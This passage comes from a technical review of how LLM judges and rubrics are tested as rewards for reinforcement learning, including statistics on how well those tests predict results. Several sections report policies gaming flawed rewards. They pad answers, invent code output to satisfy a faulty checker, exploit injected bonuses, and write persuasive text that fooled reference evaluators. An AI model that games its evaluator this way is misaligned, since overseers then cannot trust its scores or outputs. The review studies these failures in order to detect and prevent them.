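This comparison is useful because the policy was already good at following a rubric it could see. Before training, the panel gave its medical answers 0.75 when it had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weaker judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so the measure had a stable target.

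Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then flatten will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so the timing of the peak is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weaker judge, the gap then stalled or widened again, while nothing in the judge's own reward indicated that training should stop.

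Longer answers don't explain this. Answers grew more under the weaker judge (by a factor of 4.1 in medicine, compared with 2.8 under the stronger judge), but the gap closed further under the stronger judge. Using the gap to decide when to stop training had only a small practical benefit in these runs. For the three policy sizes trained with the weaker judge in medicine, stopping where that judge's reward peaked lost between 0.5 and 1.8 points of panel reward out of 100, while stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13.

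### When the rubric is incomplete

Even the medical policy trained with the stronger judge was rated worse than the starting model on general quality. The three panel models compared its final answers with the starting model's answers to 500 questions. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they rated general quality without them.

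| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One reason may be that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. These inclusion criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of penalty criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers became nearly three times as long.

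Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the policy met more of the "presence" criteria on a question, its answer tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01). So the policy may have added errors mainly by making more claims, rather than by getting a larger share of them wrong. These are correlations within one run, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

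No criterion-following benchmark can detect this problem, because the benchmark takes the rubric as given. The difference between a reward and the quality people want has two parts:

reward − quality = (reward − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − quality)

A criterion-following score concerns only the first part. In the blockchain example, suppose an answer meets all three criteria and then adds ten paragraphs containing invented history. The rubric has no criterion about length or other facts, so the correct score is 1.00, while a short, accurate answer without an everyday comparison gets 0.85. A judge that returns exactly these scores has made no error and should get full marks on a benchmark, but GRPO will still push the policy toward the padded answer. The exploitation rate would be zero, and the self-internalization gap could keep closing, because it measures how well the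 policy has learned the rubric.

The stronger judge reduced the damage. When GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without the rubric, quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The static scores therefore also ranked the judges correctly on quality outside the rubric, but neither judge trained a policy that beat its starting point. The best of the four policies won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with its starting point.

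The judges' preference for the starting model depends partly on the prompt they were given. In the comparison without rubrics, the researchers told the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are themselves a general rubric that covers what the training rubrics left out. They are sensible for medical advice, but people might weigh completeness differently, and no human raters compared the answers. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, people who compared answers blind strongly preferred a policy trained on science rubrics. That policy began as a base model with no training in following instructions, so it had much more room to improve.

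The decline was also milder on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues point to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give errors and unwanted content 22.5 per cent of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges didn't see them when giving these ratings. A more likely reason is that answer length grew less, to 1.7 times the original.

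### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The weaker judge's errors were frequent and mostly generous, so the problem was visible in its static score. A rare error can do more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic, where a program can check every answer, and added known faults to the checker. One faulty checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python".

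Under the first error, the policy mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word, so its accuracy levelled off too low. Under the second, it learned to write text that looked like code and to invent the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports resulting accuracies of 64.3 and 0.6 per cent respectively, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. Training could collapse even when the checker's false-positive rate was very low at first. In another comparison, a one-sided error caused a collapse, but a symmetrical version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

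Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a rubric judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, one for each combination of four features and two sets of tasks. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, starting anywhere from update 68 to update 478.

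When exploitation began depended on how the feature related to good answers early in training. It began after update 450 in the two runs where good answers were least likely to have the feature, and by update 116 in the two where good and bad answers were about equally likely to have it. When the feature is more common in good answers, training that rewards their good qualities also makes the feature more common. A static test that measured the size of the bonus would have rated all eight judges as equally biased, and a run of 300 updates would have missed three of the six failures.

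These experiments show that average error is the wrong thing to measure, but they don't rule out a useful static test. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* with a test of the direction of errors. Their policy had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action, and software could calculate exactly which facts had mattered. Before training, they gave each judge pairs of explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one.

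One judge checked only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, so it couldn't detect padding. It chose the worse explanation 21 per cent of the time. The policy trained with it learned to cite nearly everything, and the judge's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact judge raised the true score to 0.87. A judge with heavy random noise chose the worse explanation 31 per cent of the time, but its errors only weakened training.

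The pre-training measurements, together with a short trial of how often the reward saturated, predicted the kind of failure but didn't reliably predict its size. The size changed when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and software.

### Similar agreement, different policies

The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study differed widely in static agreement. The judges in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study had similar static agreement but still produced very different policies. Liu, Yu and colleagues' reasoning judges also did well in the comparison with Raychev and colleagues' study.

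The reference evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning and scores (*distillation*), then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the reward for GRPO training of up to 1,200 updates.

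The static measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the judge's scores with the reference evaluator's on 738 stored examples. A value of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the reference evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell after an early rise |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | kept rising |
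| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell after an early rise |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | failed to reach a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | failed to reach a high level |

Agreement did not distinguish judges whose policies later deteriorated from those whose policies did not. The judge with the highest agreement trained policies that later deteriorated, and two 4B judges whose agreement differed by less than a point had opposite results. With only 738 examples, some of these differences in agreement may be noise, which is another reason not to use them to choose a judge.

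The top row is the most relevant to criterion following. The reference evaluator wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14B judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when it supplied the reward. On stored answers, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it. Policies trained with the judge still learned to earn nearly perfect scores from it while their scores from the reference evaluator fell.

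This judge gave one overall rating rather than a verdict on each criterion. Its agreement score measures how well it predicted the reference evaluator's ratings, not whether it applied the rubric correctly. So the experiment shows that supplying good criteria doesn't make a judge safe to optimise against, but it doesn't show how a judge with a high criterion-following score would have done.

Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline and produced higher peaks, but neither they nor penalties for drifting from the starting policy prevented the decline. Longer reasoning helped. When Liu and colleagues distilled 8B judges from reasoning that averaged about 43 or 200 tokens instead of 980, both agreement and the resulting policies got worse.

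### Policies that fooled the reference evaluator

The policies' answers call the distilled judges' success into question. The policies' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then shot up. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that all of them combined an unhelpful response with text designed to convince an evaluator that it deserved a high score.

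The reference evaluator kept accepting these answers after the researchers added warnings to its prompt. GPT-4.1 also accepted them. The policy scored about 90 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, ranking above several much stronger models.

Both types of judge led to reward hacking, but the reference evaluator detected it in only one case. A judge that has learned to reason like the evaluator probably shares its weaknesses, in which case a policy that learns to mislead the judge will also mislead the evaluator. Some of the slower, earlier improvement may have been real, but the study did not measure it independently.

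GPT-OSS-120B was also the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Their runs ended before update 500, earlier than the sudden rise in the other study. The two set-ups differ in prompts, batch sizes and the form of the judge's verdict, so their update counts aren't directly comparable. But a flat exploitation rate in runs this short doesn't show that the rate would have stayed flat in longer ones.

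### Two opposite results on reasoning judges

Raychev and colleagues found that story-writing policies were usually worse when trained with reasoning judges than with judges that only gave an answer. This conflicts with the results of Liu and colleagues, possibly because Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were not trained by distillation. The results agree for judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, which both studies tested.

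This explanation has better support than the others because it rests on a comparison within one study, in which Liu and colleagues started from the same models and changed only whether distillation came first. They also report that the later reinforcement learning mainly fixed badly formatted output, so most of what the judges learned came from distillation.

Distilling a judge from another model's reasoning has not been shown to work on stories. Raychev and colleagues distilled a 4B judge from the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, but it reached only 64.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.2 per cent with reinforcement learning, and they don't report training a policy with it. Their reference evaluator gave answers without reasoning, so they had none to copy from it.

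Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges made worse rewards than their answer-only judges, even though they were more accurate on stored stories. Reasoning judges might be worse at judging creative writing in general, but that wouldn't explain this result. In *LitBench* (2025), the source of the story preferences used in the study, adding written reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy to 72 per cent.

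The judges' verdict format is also an unlikely cause. Raychev and colleagues' judges compared two answers, while most of Liu and colleagues' judges scored one at a time. But when Liu and colleagues trained judges to compare pairs, the reasoning judge again produced the policy that the reference evaluator preferred. Training length is harder to rule out, because the story-writing runs lasted about 460 updates and the largest gains in the other study came after update 700.

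Distillation may also have worked only because it made Liu and colleagues' judges more like their reference evaluator. The winning judges in both studies resembled the reference evaluator. Researchers could help separate good judgement from imitation by distilling a judge from a different model's reasoning and having people rate the policies trained with it.

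## What a better-validated test would measure

Verdict accuracy on stored responses can miss faults that matter in training, so several research groups have tested other measurements against trained policies. *R-Align* (February 2026) reports the highest correlation so far, for a score based on both a judge's verdicts and its reasons.

### Right verdicts for the right reasons

Suppose someone writes that their presentation went terribly. One answer comforts them and gives a short list of tips, while the other lectures them about the amygdala. A judge that prefers the first answer because it has bullet points is right for the wrong reason, and a policy trained with that judge may learn to add bullet points instead of showing sympathy. *R-Align* measures how often judges avoid this:

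Fidelity Score = verdicts that are right and have the right reasons / all verdicts

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair of responses, then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. For HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, the model based its reference explanations on the annotators' comments.

The researchers used seven judges to train Qwen3-8B with PPO and averaged each policy's results over eight tests. The judges' Fidelity Scores on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with those averages, compared with 0.366 for their verdict accuracy. The gap was similar on two other benchmarks.

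| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Fidelity Score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | collapsed during training |

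RRM-32B accounts for much of the gap between the two correlations. It was as accurate as Qwen3-14B but had a much lower Fidelity Score, and the policy trained with it got far worse. This is a success for the Fidelity Score, but it comes from only one judge. Without RRM-32B, the correlations calculated from the published results are 0.90 for the Fidelity Score and 0.81 for accuracy.

The researchers' method could also favour the Fidelity Score. They trained two of the judges to give right verdicts with reasons that match Gemini's, which is what the score measures. These two judges trained the best policies, perhaps because Gemini's explanations taught them to judge better in general. Without these two and RRM-32B, the correlation is 0.42 for the Fidelity Score and 0.92 for accuracy. Four judges are too few to establish that accuracy is the better predictor, but the change shows how much the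 headline result depends on the three left out.

The score may also partly measure resemblance to Gemini, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, it gave the wrong reasons for only 5.6 per cent of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, the lowest rate of any model. Human annotators checked 53 of Gemini's decisions about another judge's reasons and mostly agreed with them (an F1 of 0.90).

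None of these judges received written criteria. For a judge that does, the criterion states what should decide the verdict, so a test could check whether the judge cites the right passage in the response. This would expose a judge that passes a response for meeting only part of a compound criterion, since it could quote evidence only for that part. The check wouldn't work for probes and answer-only judges, which give no reasons. Even when a judge does explain its verdict, the explanation may not describe what determined it.

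### Which responses to compare

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied how a benchmark's choice of responses affects what it predicts. They built 16 versions of a benchmark from the same 500 mathematics problems and tested 14 reward models on each.

To measure how badly each judge overoptimises, they had a policy write 1,024 answers to every problem. They then tracked the judge's score for its favourite answer, and how often that answer was correct, as the number of candidates grew. Their measure is

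γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-score curve

A γ of 0 means the judge's score rises exactly as fast as real quality. For one of the two policies, the table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line relation with benchmark score accounts for.

| Right answer | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
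| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, always from Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from different models | 0.92 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from different models | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones average 407, so a judge can often pick the right answer by its length. Using wrong answers from several models helped a great deal, but rewording a single wrong answer did not.

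The designs that best predicted γ did not best predict PPO results. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO results. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They recommend using γ to check a benchmark but not as a design goal.

The advice is sound, though this evidence for it is weak. The r² values of 0.74 and 0.83 correspond to correlations of 0.86 and 0.91, and the PPO runs covered at most ten judges, so the difference could easily be chance. A simpler explanation is that γ was measured with best-of-n, so a benchmark tuned to predict γ is tuned to predict selection. Earlier studies had found that selection and training depend on somewhat different qualities in a judge.

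Measures that sound sensible can also predict almost nothing. Wen, Lou and colleagues tried expected calibration error, which measures how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. Its correlation with PPO results was only 0.06, far lower than the correlations for the ranking measures they tried on the same responses.

### Stable verdicts and real differences

A judge that grades the same response twice may give two different verdicts. In GRPO, this makes equally good responses look different, and the update then favours one of them for no reason. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, measured the problem by having GPT-OSS-120B repeat every verdict five times on each of 16 responses to a prompt. They split the variance of the verdicts on a criterion into two parts:

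variance of a verdict = variance of p between responses + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the judge passes a particular response. Suppose a judge always passes one half of the responses and always fails the other half. Then p is 1 or 0, the last term is zero, and all the variance comes from differences between responses. If the judge flips a coin each time, p is 0.5 for every response and all the variance is noise. One round of verdicts would look the same in both cases, with about half the responses passing, so telling them apart requires judging each response more than once.

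Averaging several verdicts reduces the noise. If φ is the share of a single verdict's variance that comes from differences between responses, the share for an average of K verdicts is

reliability = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

With a φ of 0.2, one verdict has a reliability of 0.2 and the average of five has a reliability of 0.56.

Yin and colleagues used this to filter the reward during training, dropping a criterion from a prompt's rubric unless the evidence favoured a reliability of at least one half. They made exceptions for heavily weighted criteria and for cases with too little evidence. Under a slightly different rule, more than 40 per cent of the criteria in their HealthBench runs counted as unstable. A small Qwen3 policy scored 49.7 on HealthBench with the filter and 46.2 without it, averaged over three runs. Removing the same proportion of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1, so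 the benefit depended on which criteria were removed.

GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward and also graded the policies, which could have inflated the gain. But human experts who compared 100 pairs of HealthBench answers without knowing their source preferred the filtered policy's answer 72 times and the other policy's 9 times. The gain also depended heavily on the filter's setting, since raising the required confidence from 0.55 to 0.70 lowered the score to 44.6, worse than using no filter.

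They also report that the filter raised the reward's agreement with human experts on legal and financial questions from 72 to 96 per cent, which is harder to accept. The filter dropped only about 15 per cent of the verdicts, too few to remove nearly all the mistakes when 28 per cent of the verdicts were originally wrong, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

These experiments compare criteria under a single judge, so they don't show that the more stable of two judges is the better reward. A stable judge can also be consistently wrong. *Greedy decoding*, in which a model always chooses its most probable next token, made the verdicts more stable, but agreement with experts was more than 15 per cent lower than when the judge reasoned at length.

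Even the strongest judges sometimes give the same answer a different score when they grade it again. Yin and colleagues had three models each grade the same 100 answers four times. The total score changed at least once for 24 answers with GPT-6 Astra, 38 with Claude Opus 5 and 60 with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

### A proposed test

No published benchmark combines these measurements. A proposed test would still give the judge a response and a written criterion, but it would use different responses and count errors differently.

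| Part of the proposed test | Measurement | Fault it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses | All the judge measurements below, on responses from early and late in training | Errors that become common as the policy changes |
| Group ranking | Match between the judge's advantages and the correct ones | Ties, noise and reversed rankings |
| False credit | Share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met | Errors that a policy can exploit |
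| Stability | Reliability of repeated verdicts | Random differences in reward |
| Criterion types | Separate results for each kind of criterion | Weaknesses hidden by an average |
| Coverage | Match between correct rubric scores and people's overall preferences | Gaps in the rubric itself |

To collect responses from late in training, the test's builders would have to train a policy and save checkpoints along the way. They should do this with several training judges, because a policy trained with only one will have learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses, and the test would then penalise any tested judge that shares them.

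It is uncertain whether fresh responses are worth the effort. Wen, Lou and colleagues gained little by replacing RewardBench's responses with the policy's own, but they used responses from before training, when the policy had not yet learned to exploit anything. Kim and colleagues' results favour a variety of sources, so the proposed test would mix the policy's responses with those of other models.

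For group ranking, the test could compare advantages directly:

match = average over the group of (judge's advantage × correct advantage)

GRPO's advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so this average is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones. The lenient judge in the blockchain example gets 0.39, although its macro-F1 is 0.78. In the example with wide and narrow scores, the same small error leaves the correlation at almost 1.00 for the wide scores but lowers it to 0.45 for the narrow ones. A judge that scores all the responses equally would count as 0. Groups in which every response deserves the same score need a separate count, because any difference in the judge's scores there is an error that GRPO will amplify.

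The false-credit rate should be a share of the unmet criteria, because a policy can earn undeserved credit only on those. Comparing the rate on early and late responses would serve much the same purpose as tracking the exploitation rate during training. But random samples will miss rare faults. A judge that makes no mistakes on 300 unmet criteria could still have a true error rate of about 1 per cent (the usual 95 per cent bound is 3 divided by the sample size), and a policy might learn to trigger that error all the time. The test's builders could also sample several hundred responses to each prompt, keep the ones the judge scores highest, and have people check those for false credit.

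Useful criterion types to test would include compound criteria, criteria that require an explicit statement, and criteria that penalise errors. If a judge is right about 85 per cent of the time, 300 independent verdicts per type give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Errors tend to cluster within a response, so the test should use more than 300 verdicts per type to reach that precision. An overall score could weight each type by how often it distinguishes between responses from the policy a developer wants to train.

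The coverage check tests the rubric, so it should be scored separately. People would compare pairs of responses without seeing the rubric. If they often prefer the response that scores lower when the rubric is applied correctly, the rubric is missing something, and a better judge won't fix that.

### A steering check

A judge that merely recognises good answers can look good at following criteria. A proposed check is to train the same starting policy twice with the same judge, under opposed principles, and measure whether the two resulting policies diverge in line with those principles.

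The principles might be "explain without technical terms" and "use precise technical terms". Suppose half of the starting policy's answers avoid technical terms, and two judges give these invented results:

| Principle during training | Plain answers with judge X | Plain answers with judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Explain without technical terms | 85% | 80% |
| Use precise technical terms | 20% | 75% |

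With only the first principle, both judges would seem to follow instructions well. The second run shows that judge Y rewards plain language regardless of the principle. If a judge's rewards didn't depend on the principle, both runs would produce the same policy and the judge would score zero on this check, apart from chance. The check also needs two runs under the same principle, to measure how much policies differ by chance, and a measure of factual accuracy, which neither principle should change.

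Static benchmarks could include an easy-to-run version of this check. Each pair of responses would appear under both principles, with the correct choice reversed. A judge that ignores the principle would then get exactly half the items right, however well it recognises general quality.

### How to validate the test

The proposed test would itself need validation, since a measure can fit the theory and still fail to predict anything. The main step would be to train copies of one starting policy, each with a different judge and everything else held fixed. The judges should include a few poor ones, but the results should also be reported without them, since a test that detects only broken judges is of limited use. Some judges should come from the policy's own model family and some from others, because of the possible lineage effect.

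The reference evaluator should come from a different model family than any of the judges, and people should compare a sample of the final answers without knowing which policy produced them. Saving policies throughout training would show whether the test predicts the peak result, the final result, or neither. The analysis should also include a benchmark of general ability, because a criterion-following test is worth the effort only if it predicts something that general ability doesn't.

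The analysis should include *regret* as well as correlation. Regret is Shang and colleagues' term for the share of the best available gain that a developer loses by choosing the top-scoring judge. Correlation alone doesn't measure this loss, since ranking two almost equally good judges in the wrong order lowers the correlation but causes almost no regret.

Researchers should fix the test's scoring rule before they see the training results for some of the judges, then use it to predict those results. Otherwise they may pick a rule only because it happens to fit the data best. In a study of 15 judges, if 16 measures were unrelated to each other and to training results, the best of them would still show a correlation of about 0.47 on average.

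### Fifteen judges are too few

The number of judges limits what any of these studies can establish. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95 per cent interval for a Pearson correlation r from n judges:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with limits at z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

Suppose 15 judges, as many as in IF-RewardBench's validation, give a correlation of 0.6. Then z is 0.693, the margin is 1.96/√12 = 0.566, and the limits on z are 0.127 and 1.259. Converting these limits back into correlations gives an interval of about 0.13 to 0.85, so the benchmark might be nearly useless or excellent.

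| Number of judges | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

For *R-Align*'s seven judges, the same method gives an interval of 0.68 to 0.99 for the Fidelity Score and −0.53 to 0.88 for verdict accuracy. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent judges with roughly normal scores, but six of the seven were versions of two Qwen models and the seventh was an outlier.

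Chance variation between training runs also lowers the correlation. Suppose half the variation in policy scores comes from the judges and half from the random seed. Even a perfect benchmark would then correlate at only about 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging three runs per judge would raise this limit to 0.87, by the same formula used for averaging repeated verdicts.

More judges are still usually a better use of the same budget than more seeds. With 45 training runs, a true correlation of 0.7 and the same amount of noise, fifteen judges with three runs each would show a correlation of about 0.61, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.85. Forty-five judges with one run each would show a lower correlation, about 0.5, but the interval would be 0.24 to 0.69, which is much stronger evidence that the benchmark predicts something. Researchers could reasonably train once with most judges and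 repeat the runs for perhaps five of them, to measure the noise and correct for it. The judges would have to differ substantially, since researchers would learn little about other models from 45 checkpoints of one model.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Frick and colleagues call a full training run for every judge the gold standard, but "prohibitively expensive". That is true for large policies. With small ones, Shang and colleagues' main experiment took 156 training runs, more than this proposal asks for. However, results for a policy with 1 or 3 billion parameters may not hold for a much larger one.

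Best-of-n is the most obvious substitute because it needs no training, and every judge can score the same stored responses. It still applies some optimisation pressure. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones is

log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance from the original policy is 1.8 when best-of-n selects from 16 answers, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,024. Generating 1,024 answers instead of 64 takes 16 times as many answers but less than doubles the distance, and reinforcement learning can move a policy further. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 scores per judge to calculate γ. It predicted PPO results fairly well, with an r² above 0.7, though only for mathematics and at most ten judges. Best-of-n can still fail to identify judges that select answers well but ruin policies in training.

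Training with DPO on stored responses, or with reinforcement learning for only a short time, is closer to real use but can miss reward hacking. Testing new judges on responses saved from late in earlier runs would save some of the compute that long runs need, because one set of responses could serve many judges. For runs that do go ahead, researchers can use the self-internalization gap as a warning sign of problems without needing another judge.

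Developers could combine these methods in stages. They might run the static test on every candidate judge, try the better ones with best-of-n, and train policies with only a few. Those few should include one or two judges that failed an earlier stage, because otherwise developers wouldn't find out when an earlier test rules out a good reward, as Personalized RewardBench would have done.
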